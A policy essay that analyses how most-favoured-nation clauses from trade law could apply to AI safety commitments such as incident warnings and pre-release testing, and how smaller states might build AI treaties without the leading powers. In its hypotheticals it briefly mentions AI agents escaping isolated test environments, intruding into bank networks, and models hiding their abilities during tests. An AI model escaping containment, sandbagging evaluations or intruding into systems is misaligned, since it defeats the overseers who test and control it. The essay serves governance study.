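
A most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause could entitle a smaller state to the incident warnings and test results that a leading state gives other countries. It would help less with testing before release, and for a limit on training it would add only a right to complain. The clause also depends on what the leading state has promised others, so if the United States has made no commitments to any other country, even a perfectly drafted clause would not entitle the smaller state to anything.

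*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes several proposals for international agreements on AI, but no published work seems to apply most-favoured-nation clauses to AI safety commitments. The analysis below is therefore new. It relies on trade law, and no court has tested it.

### How the clause works in trade

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have accepted several most-favoured-nation (MFN) clauses, including one for goods and one for services. The clause for goods is Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), signed in 1947. A member that gives an advantage to a product from any country must give the same advantage "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product from every other member. Advantages include lower duties, simpler customs procedures and easier rules on exports.

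Suppose the United States charges a 10% duty on bicycles and agrees to cut it to 4% for Japan, which in return admits more American beef. A Norwegian manufacturer that sends a $1,000 bicycle to New York pays $100 in duty before the cut and $40 from the day it takes effect, even though Norway has given the United States nothing in return.

Article II of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in force since 1995, applies the same rule to services and the companies that supply them. It is more flexible because each member could list exceptions when it joined. Both agreements let members form free trade areas without extending the benefits to members outside them, and both have an exception for essential security.

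Many disputes are about which products are alike. Spain once charged 7% on the types of coffee that Brazil mostly sold and nothing on milder types from elsewhere. A GATT panel ruled in 1981 that all of it was coffee, so Spain had discriminated. Governments have also written descriptions that only one country could meet. In 1904 Germany cut its duty on brown or dappled cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level, with a month's grazing each year at 800 metres or more. That suited Switzerland but excluded Denmark and the Netherlands, which had no such pastures. A leading state could do the same with AI warnings, for instance by reserving them for countries with two certified testing centres.

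### Why the United States gave up the conditional form

The American most-favoured-nation clause was conditional for almost 150 years. Under the first US commercial treaty, with France in 1778, each side would receive a favour free if the other had given it free to a third country. If the third country had given something in return, the side receiving the favour had to give the same compensation.

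A case about sugar shows how little a most-favoured-nation clause could deliver. In the 1880s, importers of sugar from St Croix, then a Danish island, claimed under an American treaty with Denmark the same duty-free entry that the United States gave to Hawaiian sugar. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 1887 because Hawaii had received this treatment in exchange for admitting American goods free of duty and promising not to lease its harbours to any other power. It would have been hard to identify a Danish promise of equal value.

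In 1923 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes switched the United States to the unconditional form of the clause, starting with a treaty with Germany. The country had become a major exporter of manufactured goods and wanted the same access to foreign markets as its competitors. Under the conditional form it had to negotiate each foreign concession separately, and it had little to offer in return because its own tariff was largely the same for everyone. Every negotiation also led to arguments about which concessions were equivalent. A treaty signed in 1928 gave Norway an unconditional clause for trade.

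The United States has since moved back towards bargaining country by country. In 2025 the Trump administration set tariffs that differed by country, contrary to the principle of Article I. On AI, the United States has concessions to trade and seldom needs equal treatment from others, so it would probably insist on a conditional clause.

### Benefits of the same kind

The International Law Commission collected the general rules in its *Draft Articles on Most-Favoured-Nation Clauses* (1978). States never turned the draft into a treaty, but it is a convenient guide to how lawyers read these clauses. The main limit it sets is that a state can claim only benefits within the clause's subject matter, which lawyers call the *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind") rule. For example, a country cannot use a most-favoured-nation clause on trade to demand the extradition of a criminal because its partner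 extradites criminals to another country.

For the same reason, Norway's existing trade clauses would not entitle it to AI incident warnings, which give no advantage to any Norwegian product or service. Norway would have a better argument about AI chips, because GATT Article I covers exports. It could object if the United States licensed chip exports to Sweden but refused them to Norway. The United States would reply that its security was at stake, and it has long maintained that only it can judge that.

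Four other rules in the draft matter for an AI clause.

- Price: a clause that mentions no compensation is unconditional, even if the third state paid for its benefit.
- Secrecy between partners: the United States and Japan cannot defeat Norway's right merely by agreeing to keep a benefit to themselves.
- Duration: the right begins when the third state receives the treatment and ends when that treatment stops.
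- Freedom to differ: the parties can change any of this in their own treaty.

### What trade agreements say about AI

Newer trade agreements mention AI but contain almost nothing about safety that an MFN clause could extend to other states. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, count 18 agreements that deal with AI to some extent. They trace the first separate article on AI to a 2020 agreement between Australia and Singapore. Most of the AI provisions commit the parties only to do their best to cooperate or exchange information. Kushe and Mugdha also cite a WTO finding that just 2% of regional trade and digital economy agreements had any explicit AI provision by October 2025.

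A broader count gives a similar result. In *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, Khorana and Mahate (2026) scored 16 agreements among 50 countries on how prominent and how binding their "AI-relevant" rules were. The average was 30 out of 75. The rules fall into five categories, all concerning data and none concerning model safety: privacy, cross-border transfers, public access to government data, the location of computers, and digital infrastructure.

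States can write firm digital rules in trade agreements when they want to. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids each country to block cross-border data transfers for business, with narrow exceptions. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asian trade pact, has a similar rule, but a footnote lets each government decide whether an exception is necessary. An AI safety clause with that footnote would do little to bind governments.

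Kushe and Mugdha propose that future trade agreements require the parties to notify each other of AI safety incidents that may cross borders. If the United States and Japan adopted such a requirement, Norway's new AI clause would extend it to Norway, unless the United States had exempted its trade agreements from the clause. Norwegian negotiators should expect the United States to ask for that exemption. They should also check the rules on source code, because several agreements forbid governments from demanding it as a condition of market access. Kushe and Mugdha want future agreements to confirm that governments may still ask about security and resilience.

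### Norway and the US-China channel

Suppose Norway has a treaty in which the United States promises to treat it no worse than any third state in "warnings of AI incidents and exchanges on the testing of frontier models". Suppose also that the United States and China begin to use their incident channel, which so far rests only on a political announcement. What Norway could claim under its treaty would depend on the content of each message.

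If the United States tells China within 24 hours that an American AI agent has entered a Chinese bank's network, equal treatment for Norway would be a warning within 24 hours, in the same detail, when an American agent enters a Norwegian bank's network. Norway cannot demand a copy of the warning to China, because the *Draft Articles* compare the treatment of people and things in the same relationship to each state, in this case each state's own banks.

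A general warning is different because the danger has no particular connection with the country being warned. If Washington told Beijing that a new type of agent can escape from a common kind of isolated test environment, Norway could ask to receive the same warning at the same time.

American and Chinese officials might also compare methods for detecting whether a model hides its abilities during a test. Norway could claim what the Americans explained to the Chinese, but not what the Chinese explained in return, because only the United States made the promise. Norway would need a clause with China to claim the Chinese half. Chinese officials may be wary of such a clause because Western powers used one-sided clauses in the nineteenth century to claim whatever China had conceded to any of them. *First report on the most-favoured-nation clause* (Ustor, 1969) includes the MFN rights that states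 acquired in Asia and Turkey in its history of the clause.

The clause would give Norway a legal right to American warnings, which China itself lacks. China receives them through a political channel, but the draft compares the treatment that states actually receive, whatever its legal basis, so the United States would have to warn Norway equally for as long as it warned China. Washington could end that obligation at any time by ceasing to warn China. Norway should therefore ask for a fixed minimum, such as notice within 72 hours, and use the clause only to improve on it.

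The US government can share only the information it has. In October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If developers comply, the government should have more to share with other countries.

Norway would also have trouble finding out what China had received, because governments publish their tariffs but not their diplomatic messages. The treaty could require the United States to report every quarter how many warnings it had sent to other states, how quickly, and of what type, though Norway would still have to trust that the reports were accurate.

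Under an unconditional clause, Norway would owe nothing for a warning beyond what it had promised in the original treaty, but under a conditional one it would have to match what China gives in return. China reports incidents at its own frontier laboratories, and Norway has no such laboratories. If "equivalent" means information of equal value, Norway can't provide it, and its claim would fail as the sugar importers' did. If it means the same kind of conduct, Norway only has to report incidents on its own territory, including in foreign companies' data centres, which is easy. The treaty should settle this by stating in advance what Norway must provide, for example notice within 72 hours of any incident in a Norwegian data centre, preserved records, and the loan of two testers.

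A most-favoured-nation clause should also state whether it covers dispute settlement. If the United States let Japan take complaints to arbitration, Norway might claim the same right under its own clause, but tribunals have disagreed about such claims. In 2000 one tribunal allowed an Argentine investor in Spain to use the better procedure in Spain's treaty with Chile. In 2005 another refused a similar request against Bulgaria.

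### The five requests

The table applies both forms of the clause to the five things a smaller state might ask for. In each case the United States has promised something to another country, and Norway has an MFN clause that covers the subject.

| Request | American promise to a third state | Norway's claim | Likely price if the clause is conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Japan hears within 24 hours | Notice within 24 hours of incidents that affect Norway | Notice of incidents in Norwegian data centres |
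| Test results | Canada receives the US government's report on each new model | The same reports on the same day | Norway's own test reports |
| Testing before release | British testers get four weeks with each model | Four weeks with the same version | Qualified testers, secure premises and a share of the findings |
| Limits on training or use | China receives a promise that no agent in training will have unmonitored internet access | A right to complain if a company breaks the limit | The same limit on training in Norway |
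| Compensation | Australia recovers the cost of repairing a public system | Repair costs on the same terms | Compensation for Americans harmed by agents run from Norway |

The clause works best for warnings and reports, the first two requests, because they can be withheld from particular states and are easy to copy. Compensation can also be withheld, but Norway would get the same rule as Australia, not the same sum. If the damage came to $200,000 in Oslo and $5 million in Canberra, each government would recover its own loss.

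If the United States promised China that it would limit AI training, the limit would protect Norway even without a most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause, because safer agents lower the risk for everyone. But if a company broke the limit, only China would have a claim under an ordinary bilateral treaty, and China might overlook the breach in exchange for something else. An MFN clause could let Norway complain in its own name and ask for the breach to stop.

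A most-favoured-nation clause between the United States and Norway would need careful wording. If the United States broke a limit it had agreed with China, it could argue that it was treating Norway and China equally badly and so had not discriminated. The clause should therefore give Norway the same legal rights as China, as well as the same treatment in practice. If the United States and China agreed to drop the limit, Norway would lose its right too.

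### Which governments see models before release

In 2026 the United States and Britain had the best-documented official access to unreleased American models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. China's government sees Chinese models before the public does because companies must register them.

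AI companies give Britain access to their models voluntarily. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to compel them to share anything, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI had tested OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, before its release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The administration dropped its request in October, after an interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri put at 17 days.

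Britain then confirmed that it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Other governments have had much less access. In April, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* cited a Politico survey of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency said it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. The German agency had not been able to test the model, though AISI already had.

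In June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos. *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* reports that the Japanese government, which had been asking for access, was among them. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful 'Mythos' AI* names Sweden and the Netherlands among the countries, but not Norway. The organisations received Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. This access is useful, but it gives a government no say over whether Anthropic releases the model.

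The American order of 12 June soon interrupted the programme. Some early users, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was left without access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). When the department lifted the restrictions, Mythos 5 was still available only to selected American companies (Digi.no, *USA fjerner Anthropics KI-begrensninger*). ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic's first offer, but not the newer 5.1 (confirmed by the Commission in Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026).

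A most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause would have only partly helped Norway. It would have required the United States to treat Norway as well as any other foreign country, but the United States could still have examined every model first. (A promise to treat foreigners as well as one's own citizens is a separate commitment, called national treatment.) Norway could have objected if the US government had let companies share a model with Britain but not with Norway. It would have had no claim if a company had simply preferred British testers, because the company is not a party to the treaty.

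Equal terms would mean the same version of the model, with the same safeguards removed, for the same length of time and with the same help from the company's engineers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with institutes like AISI. If all 11 institutes tested for four weeks each, one after another, the company would wait 44 weeks to release its model. To avoid that delay, the institutes would have to test at the same time, and the company would have to support 11 teams and protect 11 points of access.

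Few of those teams could match the testing done by Britain's AISI, which spent five months building its hardest test, a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). An institute with a dozen staff can't build a new test like that every time a model solves the old one.

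A shared test would be more realistic. Norway would send two specialists to a joint team, and every participating government would receive the findings. Trade law offers a precedent for deciding who may take part. Under GATS, a country that recognises another's professional licences need not recognise everyone's, but it must give other members a fair chance to negotiate similar recognition. Norway could likewise have the right to qualify by meeting the same standards as Britain, but no automatic right to access the AI model.

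### Free riding, smaller promises and secrets

Trade negotiators have long worried that unconditional MFN rewards countries for waiting. If Japan makes concessions to get a tariff cut and Norway gets the same cut without making any, Norway has little reason to make concessions for the next one. In 2009, the economists Rodney Ludema and Anna Maria Mayda tested this on American tariffs. They found lower duties on products that came from a few large exporters, where fewer countries could benefit without making concessions. This is what one would expect if free riding discourages tariff cuts.

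Sending a warning to one more country costs the United States almost nothing, unlike extending a tariff cut. But Japan may regret lending its testers to get 24-hour warnings if Norway receives them without lending any, and the next country may refuse to lend its own. A conditional clause that states publicly what a country must contribute in return solves this for Norway. It could exclude Sierra Leone, which has few testers to lend, so poorer states need a smaller required contribution. They might only have to name an office that answers at any hour and preserve evidence after an intrusion. The *Draft Articles* already allow something similar in trade, where a rich country cannot use its MFN clause to claim special preferences meant for developing ones.

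A more serious worry is that the two leading states would promise each other less. An American official may hesitate to tell Beijing about a weakness at an American laboratory if Washington must also tell 50 other governments within the hour. Washington might also offer China notice within 72 hours instead of 24 to avoid having to meet the shorter deadline for everyone. Smaller states could then get slower warnings and face a higher risk of a crisis between the two powers.

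The clause could avoid much of this by excluding messages meant to prevent a military misunderstanding, and by letting the United States delay general warnings to other states until a repair is available. Norway would still get the same deadline as China for incidents on its own territory. But no drafting removes the problem entirely, because as long as a concession to China creates an obligation to Norway, American negotiators have a reason to offer China less.

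Wider sharing also makes leaks more likely, and a warning that explains how an agent broke in can teach others to do the same. Microsoft has dealt with this risk in a programme that gives security companies early details of flaws in its software. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese participant for breaching the confidentiality rules. In 2025 it stopped sending sample attack code to participants in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China, and gave them a general description instead.

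AI warnings could have similar tiers.

1. Every state receives a basic notice: what happened, which systems are at risk, and how to protect them.
2. States whose response teams meet published security rules also receive technical details, such as the traces that the agent leaves.
3. States that contribute vetted testers to joint work also see the full findings, including how the agent got in.

Most-favoured-nation treatment would apply within each tier, so Norway and Japan would receive the same technical details if both met that tier's rules. The weak point is admission to the upper tiers, because the United States could write rules that suit its friends, as Germany once wrote a tariff category to fit Swiss cattle. Publishing the rules would help, as would letting a panel that includes smaller states hear complaints about refusals.

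### Equal offers from companies

A company could make the same promise. For example, OpenAI could offer early access on equal terms to every national institute that meets its security standard. Many holders of mobile phone patents have similarly promised a European standards body that they will license their patents on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, and courts enforce that promise.

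A promise of "non-discriminatory" terms protects less than it seems to. Huawei argued that such a promise entitled it to the lower rate that Samsung had paid for the same patents. The UK Supreme Court disagreed in 2020, holding that a patent owner must offer a rate open to everyone in a similar position but need not match its best deal. The standards body that required the promise had considered a most-favoured-nation rule and rejected it. A laboratory that promised "non-discriminatory" access might likewise give Britain six weeks and Norway three if it had a commercial reason. Norway should ask for access that starts as early and lasts as long as any other foreign institute's.

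Norway could put a most-favoured-nation clause in a purchase contract with an AI company. The US government has long bought on such terms. Under many of its supply contracts, a company that cuts its price for certain other customers must cut it for the government too. Norway could apply the same rule to incident notices, so that if the company promised Germany notice within 24 hours, Norway's deadline would shorten from 72 hours to 24. The company might accept this more readily than the US government would, since it would rather run one notification system than 30. It could not promise to ignore a US government order, so the contract should at least require it to tell Norway that such an order exists, if the law allows.

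## Can a group begin without the leading states and let others join later?

Smaller states can found an agreement on frontier AI without the United States or China. An agreement to exchange incident reports or test results could be useful from the start, because members can keep the benefits to themselves and each new member brings more to share. But a limit on training would achieve little until at least the United States joined, and none of the published designs gives it a strong enough reason to do so.

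### Two models from trade

In December 1996, 29 governments agreed to abolish their tariffs on computers, chips and similar products. Their Information Technology Agreement required a critical mass, meaning it would take effect only if participants covering about 90% of world trade in these products had accepted it by April 1997. The founders covered a little over 80%, and enough others joined in time. Each participant then wrote the zero duties into its own commitments at the WTO, so every WTO member benefits. Brazil never joined and still charges duties on many of these products, but a Brazilian manufacturer can sell computers to Japan duty-free. The founders could tolerate this because outsiders accounted for so little of the trade.

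Parties to the Government Procurement Agreement open many of their public contracts to one another's companies and may shut out everyone else's. About 50 WTO members take part, more than half of them through the EU. A Norwegian company can compete for many American federal contracts on equal terms, while US law generally stops agencies from buying Chinese goods under those contracts. A state that wants to join must offer to open contracts of its own, and the existing parties decide whether the offer is good enough. China applied in 2007, but the parties have not yet accepted its offer.

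A limit on AI training resembles the tariff agreement, because safer models protect both members and outsiders. It therefore needs a critical mass, and on Epoch's figures even the United States and China together hold only 82% of the world's AI computing power. An agreement to share incident warnings is more like the one on public contracts. It can start with any number of members and admit others as they qualify, though a strict entry test could keep poor states out for as long as the procurement agreement has kept out China. American procurement law avoids this problem for the least developed countries, including Sierra Leone, by giving them the same access as members without requiring anything in return. A group that exchanges AI warnings could do the same and lose almost nothing.

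### A single objector

The procurement agreement is part of WTO law, but a new group would struggle to get the same status for its own agreement. The WTO's founding treaty allows members to add a plurilateral agreement of this kind "exclusively by consensus", so any one of the 166 members can block it. The tariff agreement did not need that consensus because its participants only changed their own commitments.

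This rule has kept the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement out of WTO law. The text, finished in 2023, would have governments publish their investment rules and simplify permits, but would not oblige them to admit any investor. More than 120 WTO members back it, most of them developing countries. India and South Africa were among those that blocked it at the ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi in 2024, and India blocked it again at the next conference, in Yaoundé in March 2026.

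India would have had no duties under the agreement. It objects that the WTO's members never jointly decided to negotiate on investment, and that group agreements let some members set the agenda for the rest. Small states have reason to share the second concern, since they could end up outside a group that writes rules for everybody. But the consensus rule would also let the Trump administration, which opposes global governance of AI, block an agreement on AI safety.

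A group on AI safety would do better to write a separate treaty. The group would lose access to the WTO's dispute procedure, but it could choose its own entry rule. Open accession is the safest rule for latecomers because it avoids the veto that each party to the Council of Europe's AI convention has over many newcomers.

### Why voluntary groups stay small

In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in an environmental agreement that no court or police force could enforce. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In his model, such agreements usually stay small and attract many members only when cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway.

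A simple version of the model, with ten identical countries, shows why. Each unit of effort that a country puts into AI safety is worth 1 to each of the ten. The country making the effort loses half the square of the number of units, so it loses 2 if it makes 2 units and 8 if it makes 4. A country acting alone makes 1 unit, but each member of a group of four makes 4 because members count the benefit to one another.

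| Members | Effort per member | Total effort of all ten | Net gain of each member | Net gain of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

Each member of a group of three gains 11.5. A country that left would also gain 11.5 as an outsider, leaving a group of two, so it has no reason to go. Each member of a group of four gains 14 but would gain 15.5 by leaving, so it leaves. The group therefore stops at three, although all ten countries would be far better off if they all joined. With these assumptions, the limit is three whether there are ten countries or a hundred.

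Real countries differ in how much they could contribute to a limit on AI training. The United States alone could provide most of the effect, so an agreement needs few members, but no number of other members can make up for its absence.

A penalty on outsiders changes the result. In the example, the fourth member would stay if it faced a penalty of more than 1.5 for leaving, such as a tax the other three put on its exports. A members-only benefit worth more than 1.5 would work equally well. Keeping all ten together would take a penalty of more than 31.5, because a country that left would get 81.5 instead of 50.

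William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, tested the idea on climate policy in 2015. He modelled 15 world regions and a club whose members charged a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, no club survived. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. With a price of $100, even the highest tariff he tried, 10%, did not keep every region in the club. The penalty needed rises with the cost of the commitment, and may be larger than members can impose.

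Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to prevent them from doing so. Smaller states cannot make that assumption about the United States. The strength of the penalty also depends on the size of the club's combined market, so a club without the largest economies can put less pressure on them.

### Ozone, nuclear tests and nuclear weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined a critical mass of members with trade penalties for outsiders. It took effect once at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Parties then had a year to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties. Later they also banned imports from non-parties of some products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stopped exporting the chemicals to them. A non-party could avoid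 these restrictions by showing that it complied with the protocol anyway.

Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for their new equipment. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was set up. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, also joined in 1992, and the trade limits were probably one reason. Every UN member is now a party.

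The treaty had three advantages that an AI agreement would lack. The United States was both the largest producer of the chemicals and one of the treaty's strongest supporters, industry was close to having substitutes, and customs officers could stop shipments of refrigerant at ports. Customers can use an AI model over the internet, so it doesn't have to pass through a port.

The negotiators of the 1996 nuclear test ban, by contrast, required 44 named states, all with nuclear reactors, to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force. Britain, China and Russia insisted on this so that India, Pakistan and Israel could not stay out while others were bound. India announced before the text was finished that it would not sign. The rule gave each of the 44 a veto and a reason to wait for its rivals. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, pointing out that the United States had never ratified.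 With a threshold like Montreal's, a few holdouts could not have stopped the treaty from binding the 178 states that have ratified it.

Although the test ban treaty has not entered into force, its signatories set up a preparatory commission that runs more than 300 monitoring stations, and these have detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. The commission can't send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. An AI agreement could likewise start its incident exchange straight away and delay the harder duties until enough states had ratified.

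Supporters of a complete ban on nuclear weapons began without the nine nuclear-armed states. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021 after 50 ratifications. It now has more than 70 parties, including Sierra Leone. Any state can join, and a nuclear-armed state could do so by agreeing to destroy its arsenal on a fixed timetable. None of the nine has joined, and they don't regard themselves as affected by the treaty. It doesn't penalise outsiders, and it offers members little that outsiders lack. It has not obliged any government to give up a warhead, though it may, as supporters say, have made the weapons less respectable and led some banks and pension funds to stop investing in their makers.

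Fifty smaller states could bring a ban on dangerous AI training into force just as easily. But if none of them trains frontier models, the ban would affect OpenAI no more than the nuclear weapons ban has affected the American arsenal.

### Three designs for AI

Three detailed proposals combine these elements in different ways. Researchers at Conjecture and ControlAI have drafted an agreement for middle powers, apparently the plan that Leicht thinks nobody could win support for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from a deal between the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes AI much more capable than humans would probably wipe out humanity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI,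 an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would give the work to the countries that make AI chips.

| | Middle-power agreement | MIRI draft | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | Middle powers, without either leading state | The United States and China | The United States and its chipmaking allies |
| What triggers wider effect | Members reach 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | No fixed threshold; commitments grow in stages | A fourth phase, after three that track and secure chips |
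| Treatment of outsiders | Trade limits, then sanctions and isolation; force in extreme cases | No AI chips; sanctions; force as a last resort | No large quantities of the newest chips |
| How a state joins | By accepting the red lines, joint penalties and verification | No article on accession | By passing an international agency's check of its AI rules |

**The middle-power agreement** aims to stop anyone, including a superpower, from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Until members reach both thresholds, they only declare that they are willing to act, so no early signatory has to face the United States alone. After that, they control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The text ties each further penalty to a defined red line in AI research. If a non-member crosses one, all members respond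 together, first with tighter export controls and targeted sanctions, then with embargoes and finally with complete economic isolation. Members could treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The population threshold is harder to meet. The EU and India together have roughly 21% of world output, at market exchange rates, and 23% of the world's people, so they could bring the agreement into force by themselves. Without India, the other members would need a combined population of 1.6 billion. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia have fewer than 800 million people between them, and adding Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria would still leave them short.

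The group can start without the leading states because these thresholds measure the members' ability to apply pressure, whereas the 90% threshold in the Information Technology Agreement measured the activity itself. The drafters hope that pressure will grow with membership until the United States or China sees that it could isolate the other by joining.

The United States would presumably try to break up the group before then. It could offer India lower tariffs to leave, or threaten Poland's security if it stayed. One of the drafters has accepted that the first version does not solve this problem and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. He also argued that governments would hold firm if they believed that losing the race meant the end of their independence. He is probably right, but few governments believe today that their independence is at stake.

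The MIRI draft's fifteen articles would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than some near-frontier models needed in 2025, and require approval for smaller runs above 10²². Parties would have to declare their larger groups of AI chips within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, but no article sets the conditions for entry into force or the procedure for joining. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to follow once the United States and China have agreed. They describe a possible path in which those two make a joint declaration and others join later.

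The initial Executive Council consists of the United States and China. Each can veto any decision, and together they can amend the agreement for everyone. Other parties may only recommend changes. Inspecting a suspicious site requires the Council's consensus, so if Kenya suspected an American laboratory of cheating, the United States could block the visit. The approval rule also applies in smaller states. A run of 10²² operations takes about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. A university in Nairobi could afford that, but it would need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present on site.

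A parallel version gives smaller states far more say. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, gives every party one vote in an annual conference. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by the conference. Eight votes are enough to order an inspection, even if the United States or China objects. An international agency approves training runs, but a run may go ahead if the agency hasn't replied within 30 days. Any party can block an amendment by rejecting it, so a party such as Sierra Leone could stop the leading states from changing its obligations. This version also has no article on accession.

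Both versions are hard on countries that do not join. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment. If any country, whether or not it had signed, appeared to be building superintelligence, any party could sabotage or bomb the facility as a last resort. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as a way to avert military conflict, since it also provides for verification and dispute settlement. A party can leave on 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its larger groups of AI chips, and it remains a possible target afterwards.

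The MIRI Technical Governance Team recognises that monitoring costs burden small countries most, since they have little intelligence capacity of their own. It proposes technical help and cost-sharing from richer members, and access to the coalition's computers for socially useful work. It also expects the United States and China to pay for most of the early monitoring, which would make it cheaper for other countries to join later.

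Some smaller states would have more influence over the terms than the draft gives them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two leaders would therefore need France, which has Mistral AI, much more than they would need Norway, and France could ask for a council seat before signing.

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement adapts a rule from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, whose parties may export nuclear material only under international safeguards. Its members would supply large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states found compliant by an International AI Agency, which does not yet exist. The founders would be the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control the main steps of chip production.

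The founders would first give each chip a unique identity and record its transfers. The records could begin with reports from six companies. Audits of suppliers would come next, followed by security features on the chips. The founders would wait until the last phase to make access to chips depend on compliance with the agency's rules. A state that was refused access could adopt those rules and apply again. Belfield argues that denial would hurt because chips go out of date too quickly for anyone to stockpile a lasting supply.

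He expects complaints that the scheme, like the non-proliferation treaty, divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips, might resent it most. He thinks the agency would probably begin without China, whose companies already face American chip controls, but the agreement would offer China a way to get those controls relaxed. Sierra Leone buys almost no advanced chips, so being refused them would hardly affect it. It would have a reason to join only if the agency carried out the other half of its proposed task, sharing research and access to AI.

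### While the leading states stay out

Belfield's agreement and the MIRI draft both need the United States from the start. Scher and colleagues say that neither leading state is worried enough to agree to a halt. The Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments could try to run the chip agreement without the United States, but that would amount to an embargo against their most important ally.

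Only the middle-power agreement could begin now, and the theory suggests that its demands are too great. A penalty must outweigh what an outsider gains by staying out. A government that expects superintelligence to give it permanent military dominance would value that more than its exports to Europe and India. The drafters seem to accept this, since they warn that economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes it is close to superintelligence. Their remaining option is to attack a nuclear-armed state, which almost no middle power could do or survive.

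The same structure would be more likely to work if the group asked for less. Suppose Australia, Canada, Kenya, Norway, Japan and Sierra Leone agreed to exchange reports of AI incidents. They could require every data centre on their territory to report, including those of American companies. If one member found an AI agent in its health system, the others could check theirs for the same traces. Outsiders would get nothing from the exchange, whereas in Barrett's model they enjoy everything the members achieve. Each new member would also make the exchange more valuable to the next. The group would still learn little about what happens inside laboratories in California or Shanghai.

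Such a treaty could take effect in two stages. The incident exchange would begin after five ratifications. A duty to buy only models that had passed an independent audit would begin once members accounted for, say, a quarter of world spending on AI services. The treaty should set the second threshold as a share of spending, because a list of required states would give each of them a veto, as in the test ban treaty. Norway could then ratify early without risking having to face Washington alone in a trade dispute.

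A drawback of starting early is that the founders write rules that suit themselves, and the leading states may later refuse a text they had no part in drafting, as the nuclear powers did with the ban on nuclear weapons. A separate protocol on warnings, on the Latin American model, would reduce the risk of refusal.

### Would trade penalties survive WTO law?

Some penalties on non-members would break world trade rules, depending on what they target. A tariff on all goods from non-members, like the one Nordhaus modelled, would break both the most-favoured-nation rule and most members' promises to limit their duties. An export ban on chips or chipmaking equipment would break the general rule against export restrictions. Refusing AI services from particular countries would probably violate the most-favoured-nation rule for services. In each case the group would need an exception.

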